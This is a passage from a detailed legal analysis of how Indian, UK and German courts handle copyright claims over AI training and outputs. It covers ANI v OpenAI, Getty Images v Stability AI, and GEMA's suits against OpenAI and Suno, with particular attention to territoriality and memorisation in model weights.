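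OpenAI's challenge matters most in the bottom row. Even in the worst case for OpenAI, ANI would not automatically get an injunction. It would also have to persuade the bench that money could not compensate it and that the balance of harm favoured an order, and Justice Bansal found against it on both points. OpenAI says it has blocked its crawlers from ANI's website, for both training and live search, so much of the dispute concerns copies OpenAI has already made and ANI stories on subscribers' sites.

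Reuters suggests that a win for OpenAI could leave Indian publishers unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts. That is right for claims under Indian copyright law if the bench rules broadly. The bench might instead hold only that a claimant must identify a restricted act in India. ANI could then try to prove at trial that scraping involved such an act.

The output claim would remain open in either case. ChatGPT delivers its answers in India, and OpenAI's only separate objection to jurisdiction over that claim was that its terms of use send disputes to San Francisco. ANI has provisionally lost the claim on the facts, because the answers it submitted were not similar enough to its articles, but it can bring better examples to trial. It may also be able to argue, though it had not pleaded this, that ChatGPT's use of live web search communicates works to the public. Guadamuz notes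 that the judge thought it might, but he doubts it himself.

The bench may also avoid the territorial question. If it agrees with Justice Bansal about fair dealing, it can dismiss ANI's appeal on the training claim on that ground alone. OpenAI would keep its win, but the next Indian publisher to sue could still cite the July finding, although it is only provisional.

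## The UK approach: a training claim dropped and a dispute over imported models

Professor Scaria, one of the Delhi court's two advisers, cited the London case *Getty Images v Stability AI* when he supported OpenAI's argument on territory. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for copying millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, but dropped that claim because it could not show that the training took place in the UK, so no English judge has ruled on it. In the High Court's 2025 judgment, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith instead decided whether Stability AI infringed UK copyright by supplying people in the UK with a model trained abroad.

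She held on 4 November 2025 that it did not. Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026.

### The claims Getty dropped

Getty went to trial in June 2025 with claims over training, outputs, database right, secondary infringement and trade marks. Shortly before closing submissions, it dropped the first three. It accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. Stability AI had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples of infringing outputs, so Getty already had most of what it could win on the output claim. The database claim depended on the other two.

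The abandoned training claim concerned the copying of images to train Stability AI's models. The company used lists of web links and captions from LAION, a German non-profit. The largest list had 5.85 billion entries. The lists contained no pictures, so the images had to be downloaded from the links. According to Stability AI, copies were stored in Amazon's cloud, and the training chips made further temporary copies. The company accepted that at least some of the images came from Getty's websites.

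Stability AI always maintained that the training took place on Amazon computers outside the UK. But it did not ask for a declaration saying so, and the judge said she therefore did not need to make a finding. Elsewhere in the judgment she wrote that it was "now accepted" that the training took place abroad, but she was recording Getty's concession, not a conclusion she had reached by weighing evidence.

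The parties later argued about how the court's order should describe the dropped claims. In a follow-up ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge chose wording to show that Getty had "fought all the way to closing submissions" before abandoning them. She wanted to prevent any later suggestion, in the UK or elsewhere, that the court had decided those claims. The order dates from 5 January 2026, according to CMS. In Delhi, Scaria accurately described how Getty dropped the claims, but the withdrawal could easily be mistaken for a ruling that UK law cannot cover foreign training.

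Apart from secondary infringement, the remaining claims were mostly about watermarks. Some versions of Stable Diffusion generated pictures with imitations of Getty's watermark, and Getty won part of its trade mark claim over them. That part of the judgment has no bearing on where training happens.

### The failed attempt to end the training claim early

Two years earlier, in July 2023, and before filing a defence, Stability AI had asked the court to throw out both the training claim and the secondary infringement claim. It had to show that Getty had no real prospect of success, and the judge was not supposed to hold a mini-trial.

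Getty offered little to show that the training took place in the UK. According to the law firm Reed Smith, only one paragraph of Getty's pleadings connected the training to the UK, and it merely invited the court to infer that Stability AI had downloaded Getty's works onto computers there. The judge did not hold this against Getty, because only Stability AI had the relevant information.

Stability AI's evidence looked much stronger. The company said it had done all the training in two Amazon data centres in the United States, and that no UK employees had worked on it. It also pointed out that Getty was suing it in Delaware over training in the United States. The judge saw no contradiction, since a company could train a model in the United States and still download some of the works in the UK.

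*Getty Images UK claims against Stability AI to proceed to full trial* (Headdon and Hulstein, 2024) describes what the judge found unsatisfactory about the rest of the evidence. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, lived in the UK, and some evidence suggested that he had personally helped develop the model. He said he was confident that no UK employee had worked on the training, but he had asked them only through lawyers or the personnel department and did not confirm that everyone had replied. Nobody had explained why data had moved from Amazon's American servers to London. Getty's expert thought the developers had probably used local computers as well as the cloud.

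Stability AI had also indicated in YouTube and podcast interviews that it had hired programmers from Ukraine and Russia and "fast tracked their residence in the UK", according to CMS's *High Court dismisses summary judgment application in Getty Images v Stability AI*. The programmers might have worked on Stable Diffusion. The judge called Mostaque's evidence "either inaccurate or incomplete" and in December 2023 allowed the claim to go to trial.

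This was a modest victory for Getty. The judge also said that the same evidence, if given at trial, would strongly support a finding that no training had taken place in the UK. About eighteen months later, Getty had Stability AI's documents and had cross-examined its witnesses, but it still could not prove otherwise. An IT specialist who had searched for company laptops in the UK accepted that the search was flawed. But Getty had to prove that copying took place in the UK, and gaps in Stability AI's evidence were not enough.

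The court's power over Stability AI, an English company, was not in doubt, although Headdon and Hulstein present the dispute over location as one about jurisdiction. Getty lacked a restricted act in the UK. The judge had restated the territorial principle in 2023, and both sides argued the training claim on that basis.

ANI argues in India that training begins with taking works from a website in the claimant's country. Getty did not make that argument, though it might have tried, since it runs a British site, gettyimages.co.uk. The English court has therefore not ruled on Justice Bansal's theory of a chain that starts in the claimant's country and ends on a foreign server.

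Reed Smith concluded from the 2023 ruling that developers should keep every part of training out of the UK and preserve evidence that they did. This sort of planning worried Justice Bansal, but it is lawful if UK copyright law does not cover the foreign copying, which is why Getty's remaining claim was about imports.

### How UK law deals with copies made abroad

The UK's rules on secondary infringement are in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 22 covers importing an infringing copy, except for private and domestic use. Section 23 covers possessing one in the course of a business, selling it, hiring it out or distributing it. Under both sections, the copyright owner must show that the defendant knew, or had reason to believe, that the article was an infringing copy.

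Section 27 defines the term. Under section 27(2), an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. That alone would rarely help against foreign goods, because making them abroad does not infringe UK copyright. Section 27(3) therefore adds a hypothetical test. An article is also an infringing copy if:

1. somebody has imported it into the UK, or proposes to; and
2. "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement".

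In the earlier example of the novel, a court in country Y would ask whether printing the book in Y would have infringed. It would have, so the imported books are infringing copies, even though they were lawfully printed in X.

This test appealed to Getty because Getty no longer had to prove where the training happened and could have the training judged by UK standards. As Headdon and Hulstein point out, UK copyright exceptions are very narrow by international comparison, and the government had dropped a 2022 proposal for a broad text and data mining exception.

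Getty argued that the file of model weights was the relevant article. Making the weights required repeated exposure to copies of its photographs, and making those copies in the UK would have been an infringement. Getty said this satisfied section 27(3), even though the finished weights contained no photographs. Stability AI replied that an "article" must be a physical object, and that an infringing copy must at some point be, or contain, a copy.

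### An article can be a file

If Stability AI had been right that an infringing import must be a physical object, the claim would have failed whatever the weights contained. Getty had pointed out in 2023 that this reading led to an odd result, because bringing Stable Diffusion into the UK on a memory stick could infringe copyright but downloading the same software could not.

The judge agreed with Getty. She found that the meaning of "article" depends on its context, which here includes the definition of copying in section 17. That definition covers storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". She thought that if making an electronic copy can infringe copyright, Parliament could not have meant to leave people free to deal in such copies.

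In 1988, electronic copies were stored on media such as floppy disks and magnetic tape. The judge relied on the principle that a statute is "always speaking", meaning that courts normally apply its words to later technology of the same kind. Stability AI cited a case about importing shoes, in which another judge had said that importation occurred when the goods physically arrived. She was not persuaded, because that judge had not been considering the meaning of import in these sections.

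The conclusion does not depend on her description of cloud storage as having "no physical instantiation", which is wrong because cloud files are stored on drives in data centres. Someone in London can download a file from an American server without any disk crossing the border. On this reasoning, a copyright owner could use the import provisions against a pirated e-book as well as a pirated paperback.

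### Why the weights were not an infringing copy

Getty nevertheless lost on the second point. By the end of the trial, both sides accepted that an infringing copy need not contain the work permanently. They still disagreed about whether an article counts as an infringing copy if it never contained the work but was made using infringing copies.

Getty and Mrs Justice Smith both relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about a memory chip that held a copy of Sony's data for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie had ruled that the chip was an infringing copy while it held the data. Getty emphasised his remark that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made". Mrs Justice Smith emphasised that the chip had contained a copy, however briefly, whereas Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one on the facts before her.

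She gave three main reasons for requiring a copy:

- The word "copy" in "infringing copy" has to mean something. Parliament defined the whole phrase in section 27, but it also defined copying in section 17, and the two should be consistent.
- The "making" that matters is the production of the article that enters the UK, which here is the recorded file of weights. It is not the earlier process of working out what the weights should be.
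- The purpose of the Act is to protect owners against copying. An article that is not a copy falls outside that purpose.

The second reason is the least convincing. Training software records the weights and adjusts them as it goes, so it is difficult to separate working out the numbers from recording them. The judge acknowledged in a footnote that "making" is harder to apply to an intangible article. Her result doesn't depend on the distinction, because her first reason still applies even if making the weights includes the whole of training.

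Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, had also argued that people should not be able to evade the law by carrying out infringing acts abroad and then importing "the fruits of those acts". Mrs Justice Smith thought this concern could not make something a copy if it was not one. Justice Bansal found a similar concern persuasive in Delhi the following year.

Her conclusion depended on a concession by Getty, which did not claim that the weights stored its photographs. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of them, although the experts agreed that it could reproduce some training images almost exactly. The ruling therefore does not protect a developer whose model contains protected works. A copyright owner who could prove that a model contained their work might succeed under the judge's reading of section 27(3).

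### What else Getty would have proved

The judge also made findings of fact in case a higher court disagreed with her about the law. Those findings would have largely favoured Getty if she had accepted its reading of "infringing copy".

| Requirement | The judge's view |
|---|---|
| There is an "article" | Yes. It can be intangible |
| The article is an infringing copy | No. The weights never contained a copy |
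| Somebody imported it into the UK | Yes for downloaded models, no for hosted services |
| Stability AI dealt with it in the course of business | Yes, by distributing models through the Hugging Face website |
| Stability AI knew or had reason to believe that it was infringing | Yes, if Getty's interpretation of the law is right |

UK users had downloaded the models many times, "perhaps running into millions". Section 27(3) does not require the defendant to do the importing, so it did not matter whether Stability AI or the user counted as the importer. A hobbyist who downloads a model for private use may therefore be exempt under section 22 while the company that distributes it is still liable under section 23.

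The evidence on the question of knowledge included an internal chat from June 2022 about getting "watermarks out of the dataset". Participants also expected people to complain about training on their copyrighted work without payment. Getty sent a formal letter of claim in January 2023.

Stability AI also offered Stable Diffusion through DreamStudio, a website that ran the model on servers outside the UK. Users received images but no copy of the model. Getty accepted that this was not importation, and the judge said that providing remote software services could not amount to secondary infringement, however she interpreted the statute.

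As a result, even Getty's interpretation would cover only some AI companies. A developer that trains abroad and lets people in the UK download the weights could be liable, but one that trains the same way and keeps its weights on foreign servers would not be, at least under these sections. This weakens the case for using import law to address offshore training, because the second developer may have far more British customers.

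### The appeal on section 27(3)

Mrs Justice Smith herself gave Getty permission to appeal. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she dealt with the matter at a hearing on 16 and 17 December 2025. She thought the appeal raised a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and that Getty had a real prospect of success.

Getty's main complaint is that the judge gave too little weight to the words of section 27, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* explains. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), Getty calls her reasoning circular and says that she did not analyse what "making" means. Getty also says that she should not have used the definition of copying in section 17 to interpret "infringing copy", and that she misapplied *Sony v Ball*.

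Getty has a reasonable textual argument. Parliament defined an infringing copy as an article whose making infringed, or would have infringed, copyright. It did not add that the article must contain the work. Assuming that only a copy can be an infringing copy makes the definition narrower than its wording suggests.

Getty's difficulty is the word "constituted". Training Stable Diffusion *involved* making copies of photographs, but those copies were in Amazon's storage and on the training chips. If involvement were enough, a chair designed abroad with pirated design software could become an infringing copy of the software when a shop imported it. Getty can reply that software is only a tool, whereas training on its photographs altered the weights themselves. That difference is real, but it does not appear in section 27(3). The judge's reading therefore seems better, though the statute is unclear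 enough that the Court of Appeal could easily disagree.

Stability AI replies that extending liability in this way is a matter for Parliament. This fits Lord Wilberforce's statement, which the judge quoted, that courts may apply old words to new facts of the same kind but "cannot fill gaps". Getty could ask why the judge updated the meaning of "article" but not "infringing copy". One answer is that a downloaded file containing a photograph is the same kind of thing as a disk containing it, while weights that contain no photograph are not.

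The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened in Getty's appeal over the issue of offshore training. The issue matters beyond photography, since a developer can copy recordings on a foreign server just as easily. But the appeal can address it only to a limited extent, because the Court of Appeal is considering what counts as an infringing copy under the import provisions, not whether UK law covers the foreign training itself. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) also notes that the appeal is limited.

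No judgment had been reported by 5 December 2026, so the High Court's interpretation still stands. If Getty wins, Stability AI would have much less left to argue, because the findings on downloads and knowledge favour Getty. Getty would still have to establish its right to sue over particular works. It has already failed to do this for two photographs because it could not prove which company had employed the photographer.

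### Could ANI use an import claim in India?

Section 51(b)(iv) of India's Copyright Act also makes it an infringement to import infringing copies, except for a single copy for the importer's private and domestic use. The Delhi judge did not list importation among the issues for trial, but ANI might try an import claim if OpenAI wins its territorial challenge.

Getty's argument would be harder to make under India's section 2(m), which requires a "reproduction" made or imported in contravention of the Act. Getty can at least argue that the UK's section 27(3) concerns how an article was made, not what it contains. ANI could not easily argue the same about the Indian definition. It would need to prove that OpenAI's weights reproduce its news articles, and Justice Bansal left memorisation to be tested at trial.

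The Indian Act also has no equivalent of the UK's hypothetical test. Making a copy in the United States does not contravene the Act, which has no force there, so ANI would have to argue that somebody contravened it by importing the copy. But section 51(b)(iv) prohibits importing only "infringing copies", which makes the definition of that term circular when applied to imports.

An Indian court would probably want to avoid this circularity, because otherwise the provision would do little about foreign-made copies, which are the most obvious thing for it to cover. The natural solution is to ask whether making the copy in India would have infringed, which is the test section 27(3) expressly sets for the UK. OpenAI could then plead fair dealing. Justice Bansal's provisional view that storage for training is fair dealing would support that defence, though he was not considering a model that permanently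 contained ANI's articles.

Even if ANI proved memorisation, it would have to show that a copy of the model had entered India. People in Delhi use ChatGPT over the internet and receive its answers without receiving the model's weights. Mrs Justice Smith's finding about DreamStudio does not bind an Indian court, but the facts are very similar, and it is hard to see what OpenAI would have imported. The position could change if OpenAI ran the model on servers in India, or if ANI sued over a model that Indian users could download.

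ANI might instead argue that an answer repeating one of its articles is an imported reproduction. This would add little to its existing output claim, which already covers text that ChatGPT delivers in India, and it would not make the storage on American servers an infringement. An import claim is therefore a poor substitute for the training claim unless ANI can show that the weights contain its articles and are located in India.

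## The Munich court in GEMA v. OpenAI: copies inside the model

In the Munich case, OpenAI's models could recite works that GEMA represents, and OpenAI ran those models on servers in several European countries, including Germany. ANI would need equivalents of both facts for an import claim in Delhi. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) held that OpenAI had infringed copyright through the song lyrics both in its models' weights and in ChatGPT's answers (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

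GEMA had not sued over the copies OpenAI made while collecting its training data, and the judges noted that those copies were not in dispute. AFP's *German court rules against OpenAI in copyright case* (2025) presented the decision as a ruling that OpenAI could not train on lyrics without a licence, but the decision is narrower than that.

### Nine songs and some simple prompts

The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". OpenAI accepted that all nine were in the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two models at issue. It has made no such admission to ANI about the particular articles in ANI's complaint.

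GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus and individual verses. ChatGPT did not search the web for any of these answers, so Justice Bansal's explanation for ANI's examples could not apply to them.

ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five songs. For the other four, it got some passages right and made up the rest. For "36 Grad", the correct part was a 25-word chorus, followed by an invented first verse.

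OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by setting up custom versions of the chatbot as "experts" on song lyrics. To show how far a user can steer a model, it submitted a riddle of thirteen small tasks, such as multiplying six by six and naming a German goalkeeper. The answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA, whose prompts were nothing like it, since a song title supplies almost none of the lyrics. They also ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex.

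### Why the weights counted as a copy

German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work through it, directly or indirectly. The judges found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that users could perceive the lyrics indirectly, using a chatbot, a screen and a simple prompt.

OpenAI objected that nobody could point to the weights that held a particular song. It said the weights reflect patterns from the whole training set, and that the probability of a given sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt. The judges replied that, in law, a copy need not be a separately identifiable piece of data. An MP3 file leaves out much of the original recording and a JPEG can scatter information about a picture across the file, yet both can be copies. The judges considered it sufficient that the model could generate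 recognisable versions of the lyrics, and did not decide how memorisation works in detail. The London judge reached a different result about Stable Diffusion, but Getty had not claimed that the model's weights stored any photographs.

Unlike India, Germany has an exception for text and data mining, which implements an EU directive. The judges divided the life of a model into three phases to decide how far it applied:

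1. In the first phase, a developer collects works and converts them into training data. The exception can cover these copies, because they only prepare for the analysis.
2. In the second, the developer trains the model. Extracting information about grammar or vocabulary is data mining, but keeping whole lyrics in the weights is not, because those copies serve no further analysis.
3. In the third, people use the finished model. The exception does not cover answers that repeat the lyrics.

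OpenAI said it had not meant its models to reproduce training data. The judges used this against it, reasoning that a copy made by accident cannot have been made for data mining. They added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the data mining exception does not cover training on protected works. That remark could matter to developers who train in Germany, but the judges did not need it to decide the case.

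The judges held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, while the user had only asked for a song.

### What the judgment says about place

The judges dealt with jurisdiction in two sentences. GEMA had sued an Irish OpenAI company, which has offered ChatGPT in the European Economic Area since 14 December 2023, and an American one, which offered it there before then. The judges based their jurisdiction over the Irish company on the EU rule for civil wrongs and over the American company on the equivalent German rule. Both rules depend on where the wrong or its harm occurred, but the judges did not say which act or harm they relied on.

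The judges were almost as brief on applicable law. GEMA sought protection for Germany, so under the Rome II Regulation, German law governed who owned the rights, how far they extended and whether OpenAI had infringed them. This choice of law does not establish that OpenAI copied anything in Germany.

LG München I made no finding on where OpenAI trained its models, though it described at length how they learn from text. The court also recorded many objections from OpenAI, but none concerned territory, so OpenAI's main argument in Delhi played no visible part in Munich.

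The judges mentioned the models' location only in the undisputed facts, where they noted that the defendants provide the models on servers at various sites in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany. In their legal reasoning, they found reproductions in the weights, in the working memory of users' devices and on the cloud servers that store chat histories, but did not state which of these were in Germany.

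The order forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in language models and contains no geographical limit. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* nevertheless describes it as a ban on storing the songs on infrastructure in Germany, which is a sensible reading because GEMA claimed protection only for Germany.

This leaves a gap in the reasoning. The judges wrote that the copies in the weights arose during training, the second of their three phases. If OpenAI trained the models in the United States, it made those copies there, and German copyright law would not cover them. The ruling on the weights would then have to rest on a later act of copying in Germany, most obviously the installation of the models on the German server.

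Even that explanation is incomplete, because the American company must account for its use of the lyrics since ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and the judges did not say whether the German server was already running then.

### How installing a model can make a new copy

The judges never held that each installation is a new copy. The argument nevertheless follows fairly directly from their definition of reproduction:

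1. A company trains a model in, say, Iowa, and the finished weights contain a song lyric. On the Munich court's view, the file of weights is a copy of the lyric.
2. The company sends the file to a data centre in Germany and saves it there. The original stays in Iowa, so there are now two files.
3. The second file has the same contents as the first, so it also contains the lyric. Somebody has therefore fixed the lyric on a storage device in Germany.
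4. German law regards whoever technically brings about the fixation as the maker of the copy. That is the company that installs the model, even if a different company trained it.
5. The owner claims protection for Germany, and the copying in step 3 took place there. German law covers it, regardless of whether the training was lawful in Iowa.

Loading the weights from disk into a chip's memory might count as another copy, because the judges regarded how long a reproduction lasts as irrelevant.

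The place of training matters much less on this argument. An American court might decide that the training was fair use, but fair use is no defence to copying in Germany. The data mining exception would not help the company either. The analysis is over by the time the company installs the model, so the installed copy has even less to do with data mining than the first file.

The owner also does not need Justice Bansal's chain of events or the UK's hypothetical test for imported articles. A company that installs a model in Germany resembles a publisher that sends a digital file to country Y and prints the book there, unlike the printer in the earlier example of the novel.

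The Munich court may since have accepted something like this. Bird & Bird's summary of the later Suno ruling lists a reproduction "through memorisation in the model in Germany" separately from the training copies in the United States (quoted in The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

The argument works only if the model has memorised the work. GEMA chose famous songs, and the judges cited research suggesting that models are most likely to memorise texts that appear many times in the training data. An obscure lyric that OpenAI copied once might leave nothing recoverable in the weights, and its author would then have no claim over the German installation. The only copies of such works may be those made during data collection and training, so their location matters as much as before.

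Where the argument applies, it puts more pressure on the developer than a claim about the model's answers. OpenAI could respond to the latter by blocking requests for lyrics. But a filter leaves the weights unchanged, and OpenAI told the court that it cannot make a trained model unlearn a particular text. It would therefore have to obtain a licence, replace the model or stop running it in Germany. OpenAI estimated that training a new model takes six months.

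### A model on American servers only

If OpenAI closed its European servers and served German users entirely from the United States, the weights would still contain the lyrics, but OpenAI would no longer copy them in Germany. The installation argument would fail because users in Munich, like those in Delhi, do not receive the weights.

GEMA would still have a claim over the answers. The judges held that an answer displayed on a user's device is also a reproduction in the device's working memory. If the user is in Munich, that copy is in Munich too. Because the judges attributed such copies to OpenAI, the company could infringe German copyright through an answer generated in America.

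The judges also found that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, because users could call them up. Copyright law treats this as a separate right, which covers giving people access to a work at places and times of their choice. The same reasoning would apply if the servers were in the United States, but a court would first have to decide whether OpenAI makes the lyrics available where its servers are or where its users are. GEMA could cite the facts that OpenAI offers its app for download in Germany and that ChatGPT answers German questions in German. The judges recorded both facts but did not explain their significance.

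| Possible infringement | Model installed in Germany | Model only on US servers |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics in the weights | New copy in Germany, if the installation argument is right | No copy in Germany |
| Answer in the memory of a German user's device | Copy in Germany | Copy in Germany |
| Saved chat history | Depends on where OpenAI stores it | Copy in the US, if OpenAI stores it there |
| Making the lyrics available to users in Germany | Infringement of German law | Probably the same, but a court would have to locate the act |

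If OpenAI moved the weights out of Germany, a reliable filter could therefore deal with the German claims, because OpenAI would no longer be copying the lyrics there or offering them to anyone. GEMA would have to challenge the weights themselves under American law.

The risk of evasion that worried Justice Bansal remains under the Munich approach, but it depends on where a company installs its model rather than where it trains it. Moving the German server to Ireland would probably achieve little, since the reproduction right comes from an EU directive and a copyright owner could claim protection for Ireland instead. To avoid the argument, OpenAI would have to serve Europeans from outside the EU, or at least from a country whose courts do not regard memorised works as copies.

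Under this reasoning, ANI would have to show that the model memorised its articles and that the model is installed in India, as it would for an import claim. Memorisation is more plausible for ANI's articles than for an article that appears once, because subscribers republish them on their own sites, but nobody has tested this in court.

### OpenAI's other objections and its appeal

OpenAI also argued that the copyright owners had consented by letting the lyrics appear on websites that did not block crawlers. GEMA denied that the owners had authorised those pages. The judges held that, in any case, owners did not have to expect people to train models on their works, let alone that the models would retain them. They also rejected OpenAI's claim to the separate exception for research organisations, because OpenAI had not alleged that it reinvested all its profits in research or worked under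 a state-recognised public-interest mandate.

OpenAI also warned that an order against the models could force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, which it argued would be far out of proportion to a dispute over nine songs. This objection has the most practical force, because the order covers a whole model over a tiny part of its contents. The judges answered that OpenAI could buy a licence and that Germans could use other companies' models. They refused OpenAI a six-month grace period because GEMA had formally warned it a year earlier, giving it enough time to train a replacement model.

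The ruling is not final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the most recent case summary lists the appeal as pending. OpenAI had estimated that a hearing was about 18 months away, which would put it in spring 2027. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the orders on the models and the answers if it deposits €200,000 as security for each order.

The law professor Achim Förster (2026) notes that some German scholars agree with the court that the model contains a copy. If the appeal judges disagree, the installation argument also fails. They could still uphold the ruling on ChatGPT's answers, since text on a user's screen can infringe copyright even if the model contains no copy.

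### The EU Court of Justice and training outside the Union

GEMA had asked the Munich judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the reproduction right binds German courts. The judges declined, partly because a Hungarian court had already referred a case to the Court about Google's Gemini chatbot and a publisher's news articles. They were confident that the Court would use that case to address the central issue of training on protected works.

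That now looks less likely. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the Court in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that the questions about training are hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still examined whether EU copyright law can protect against training outside the Union, and considered the trained model separately.

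The Advocate General's main advice was that using publishers' articles in Gemini's answers to users may breach copyright rules, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026). His opinion does not bind the Court, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation. If the Court follows him on admissibility, it will not answer the questions about training, and the Munich appeal judges may have to refer their own questions.

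## The Munich court in GEMA v. Suno: US training judged under US law

In *GEMA v. Suno*, decided on 31 July 2026, three months before the Advocate General gave that opinion, LG München I (2026) ruled on training outside the EU without applying EU copyright law to it. The court judged Suno's copying in the United States under American law and its activities in Germany under German law, and found infringement under both.

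Suno's generator takes lyrics or a description from the user, along with a style and a title, and returns two recordings within seconds. Suno did not dispute that it had trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including the songs in the case. GEMA did not initially ask for an order against this training, but added that claim on 21 October 2025. The judges allowed the addition without Suno's consent because it would avoid a second lawsuit.

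### Six songs and four infringements

The case covers the music, but not the lyrics, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". For each song, GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They repeated the same prompt between 4 times (for "Mambo No. 5") and 176 times (for "Atemlos"), and GEMA submitted the result it thought showed the copying most clearly.

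Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the similarities, because the lyrics largely dictate rhythm and melody. The judges disagreed, because a composer can set the same words to completely different tunes, and repeating a prompt does not steer the model towards a particular one. They listened to the originals and the generated tracks in court, compared the scores, and found all six works recognisable in the generated tracks.

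| Infringement | Where it happened | Law applied |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs to train the models | United States | US |
| Storing the songs in the models' parameters | Servers in Germany | German |
| Offering the public a model that contains the songs | Germany | German |
| Generating altered versions of the songs for users | Servers and users' devices in Germany | German |

The second finding fills a gap in the OpenAI ruling, where the judges had not said which server in Germany held the memorised lyrics. Suno's hosting provider stores the models on "edge servers" close to users so that music starts playing quickly, and the servers for German users are in Germany. The judges treated this storage as copying in Germany. A developer could easily have its models stored there without planning to. GEMA argued that Suno had accepted the risk of storage in Germany even if it had not chosen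 the region itself.

On the third and fourth, the judges rejected GEMA's main argument that Suno had made the songs available to the public in the specific sense used in German law, but they found that Suno had infringed the broader right of communication to the public. They thought the public was large enough, even if only one attempt in 176 produced a close copy, because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024.

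### A rule for travelling promoters

German courts usually get jurisdiction over a foreign company in a copyright case from section 32 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a claimant sue where the wrong took place. GEMA only had to plausibly allege that Suno infringed in Munich by offering its generator there, and Suno did not contest jurisdiction over its alleged acts in Germany. But section 32 would not have covered the training because, as TLBlog explains, a court with only this kind of jurisdiction over an American company would not be expected to rule on infringements outside Germany.

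GEMA got further because it is a collecting society. Section 131 of Germany's Collecting Societies Act works in two steps:

1. A society must sue either where the infringing act took place or where the infringer is based.
2. If this makes different courts competent for several disputes with the same infringer, the society may bring all its claims in one of them.

TLBlog describes the second option in step 1 as the collecting society's home, but the wording quoted in the judgment refers to the infringer's. The history of the rule also suggests that the infringer's home is meant. Berlin courts used to let the collecting society sue at its own seat over unauthorised music performances anywhere in the country, which was hard on the organisers. A 1962 bill moved these cases to the place of the infringement. To avoid overburdening the societies, it also let them combine their claims, and its drafters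 gave the example of a promoter who travels from town to town and infringes in each.

The judges relied on a principle called dual functionality to extend section 131 from the travelling promoter to Suno. Under this principle, German courts commonly infer their international jurisdiction from the domestic rules that decide which local court hears a case. On this view, if section 131 lets a society combine claims over infringements in Hamburg and Cologne, it also lets the society combine claims over infringements in Munich and the United States.

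Suno replied that the section could not give German courts power over events entirely abroad. The wording partly supports this. Step 2 applies when several courts are competent under step 1, and a German statute cannot make an American court competent, so the drafters were presumably thinking of a choice among German courts. The judges answered that the text does not require every infringement to have happened in Germany, although at least one must have. They did not consider the result excessive, since only collecting societies, which are closely regulated, can benefit.

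Suno also argued that hearing the training claim would violate the law of the country of protection. The judges rightly said that this confuses jurisdiction with applicable law. They were less convincing on whether international law allowed them to hear the claim. They found the necessary link to Germany in the "protective principle", which by their own description concerns threats to a state's important legal interests. Sparing GEMA a second lawsuit seems much less important than that. As a fallback, they relied more persuasively on GEMA being based in Germany, most of the authors being German, and the close connection between the American and German infringements.

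### American law in a German judgment

After accepting jurisdiction, the judges applied US law because GEMA wanted protection for the United States against copying there. According to TLBlog, 31 of the judgment's 137 pages deal with US law. The judges used it to decide whether the songs were protected, whether Suno had infringed, whether fair use excused the infringement and which remedies were available. They applied German contract law to the separate question of whether the composers had given GEMA the right to represent them.

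Suno had obtained the songs from YouTube by stream-ripping, by its own account between early 2023 and mid-2024. Each YouTube recording has a visible web address, where anyone can play it for free, and a hidden one, where the file is stored. To make downloading difficult, YouTube generates the hidden address with a frequently changing algorithm called the "rolling cipher", which Suno bypassed to copy the files.

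Section 1201(a) of the US copyright statute prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to a work. Suno argued that the cipher controls copying rather than access, since YouTube lets everyone listen. The Freelance reports that the judges found Suno had no lawful access to the songs.

The main dispute was about fair use. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative"; the nature of the original work; how much of the work the defendant took; and the effect on the work's market. GEMA argued that all four favoured the composers, because the songs are highly creative and Suno copied them whole to make competing music. Suno argued that it wanted only information about style and structure, and that its copying was proportionate to that purpose.

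Suno relied on two Californian rulings from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, whose judges considered training language models on books highly transformative. Both rulings help Suno less than that suggests. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot had given users infringing copies of their books, and the judge refused to excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. In *Kadrey*, Meta won largely because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and the judge expected training without permission to be unlawful in many other cases.

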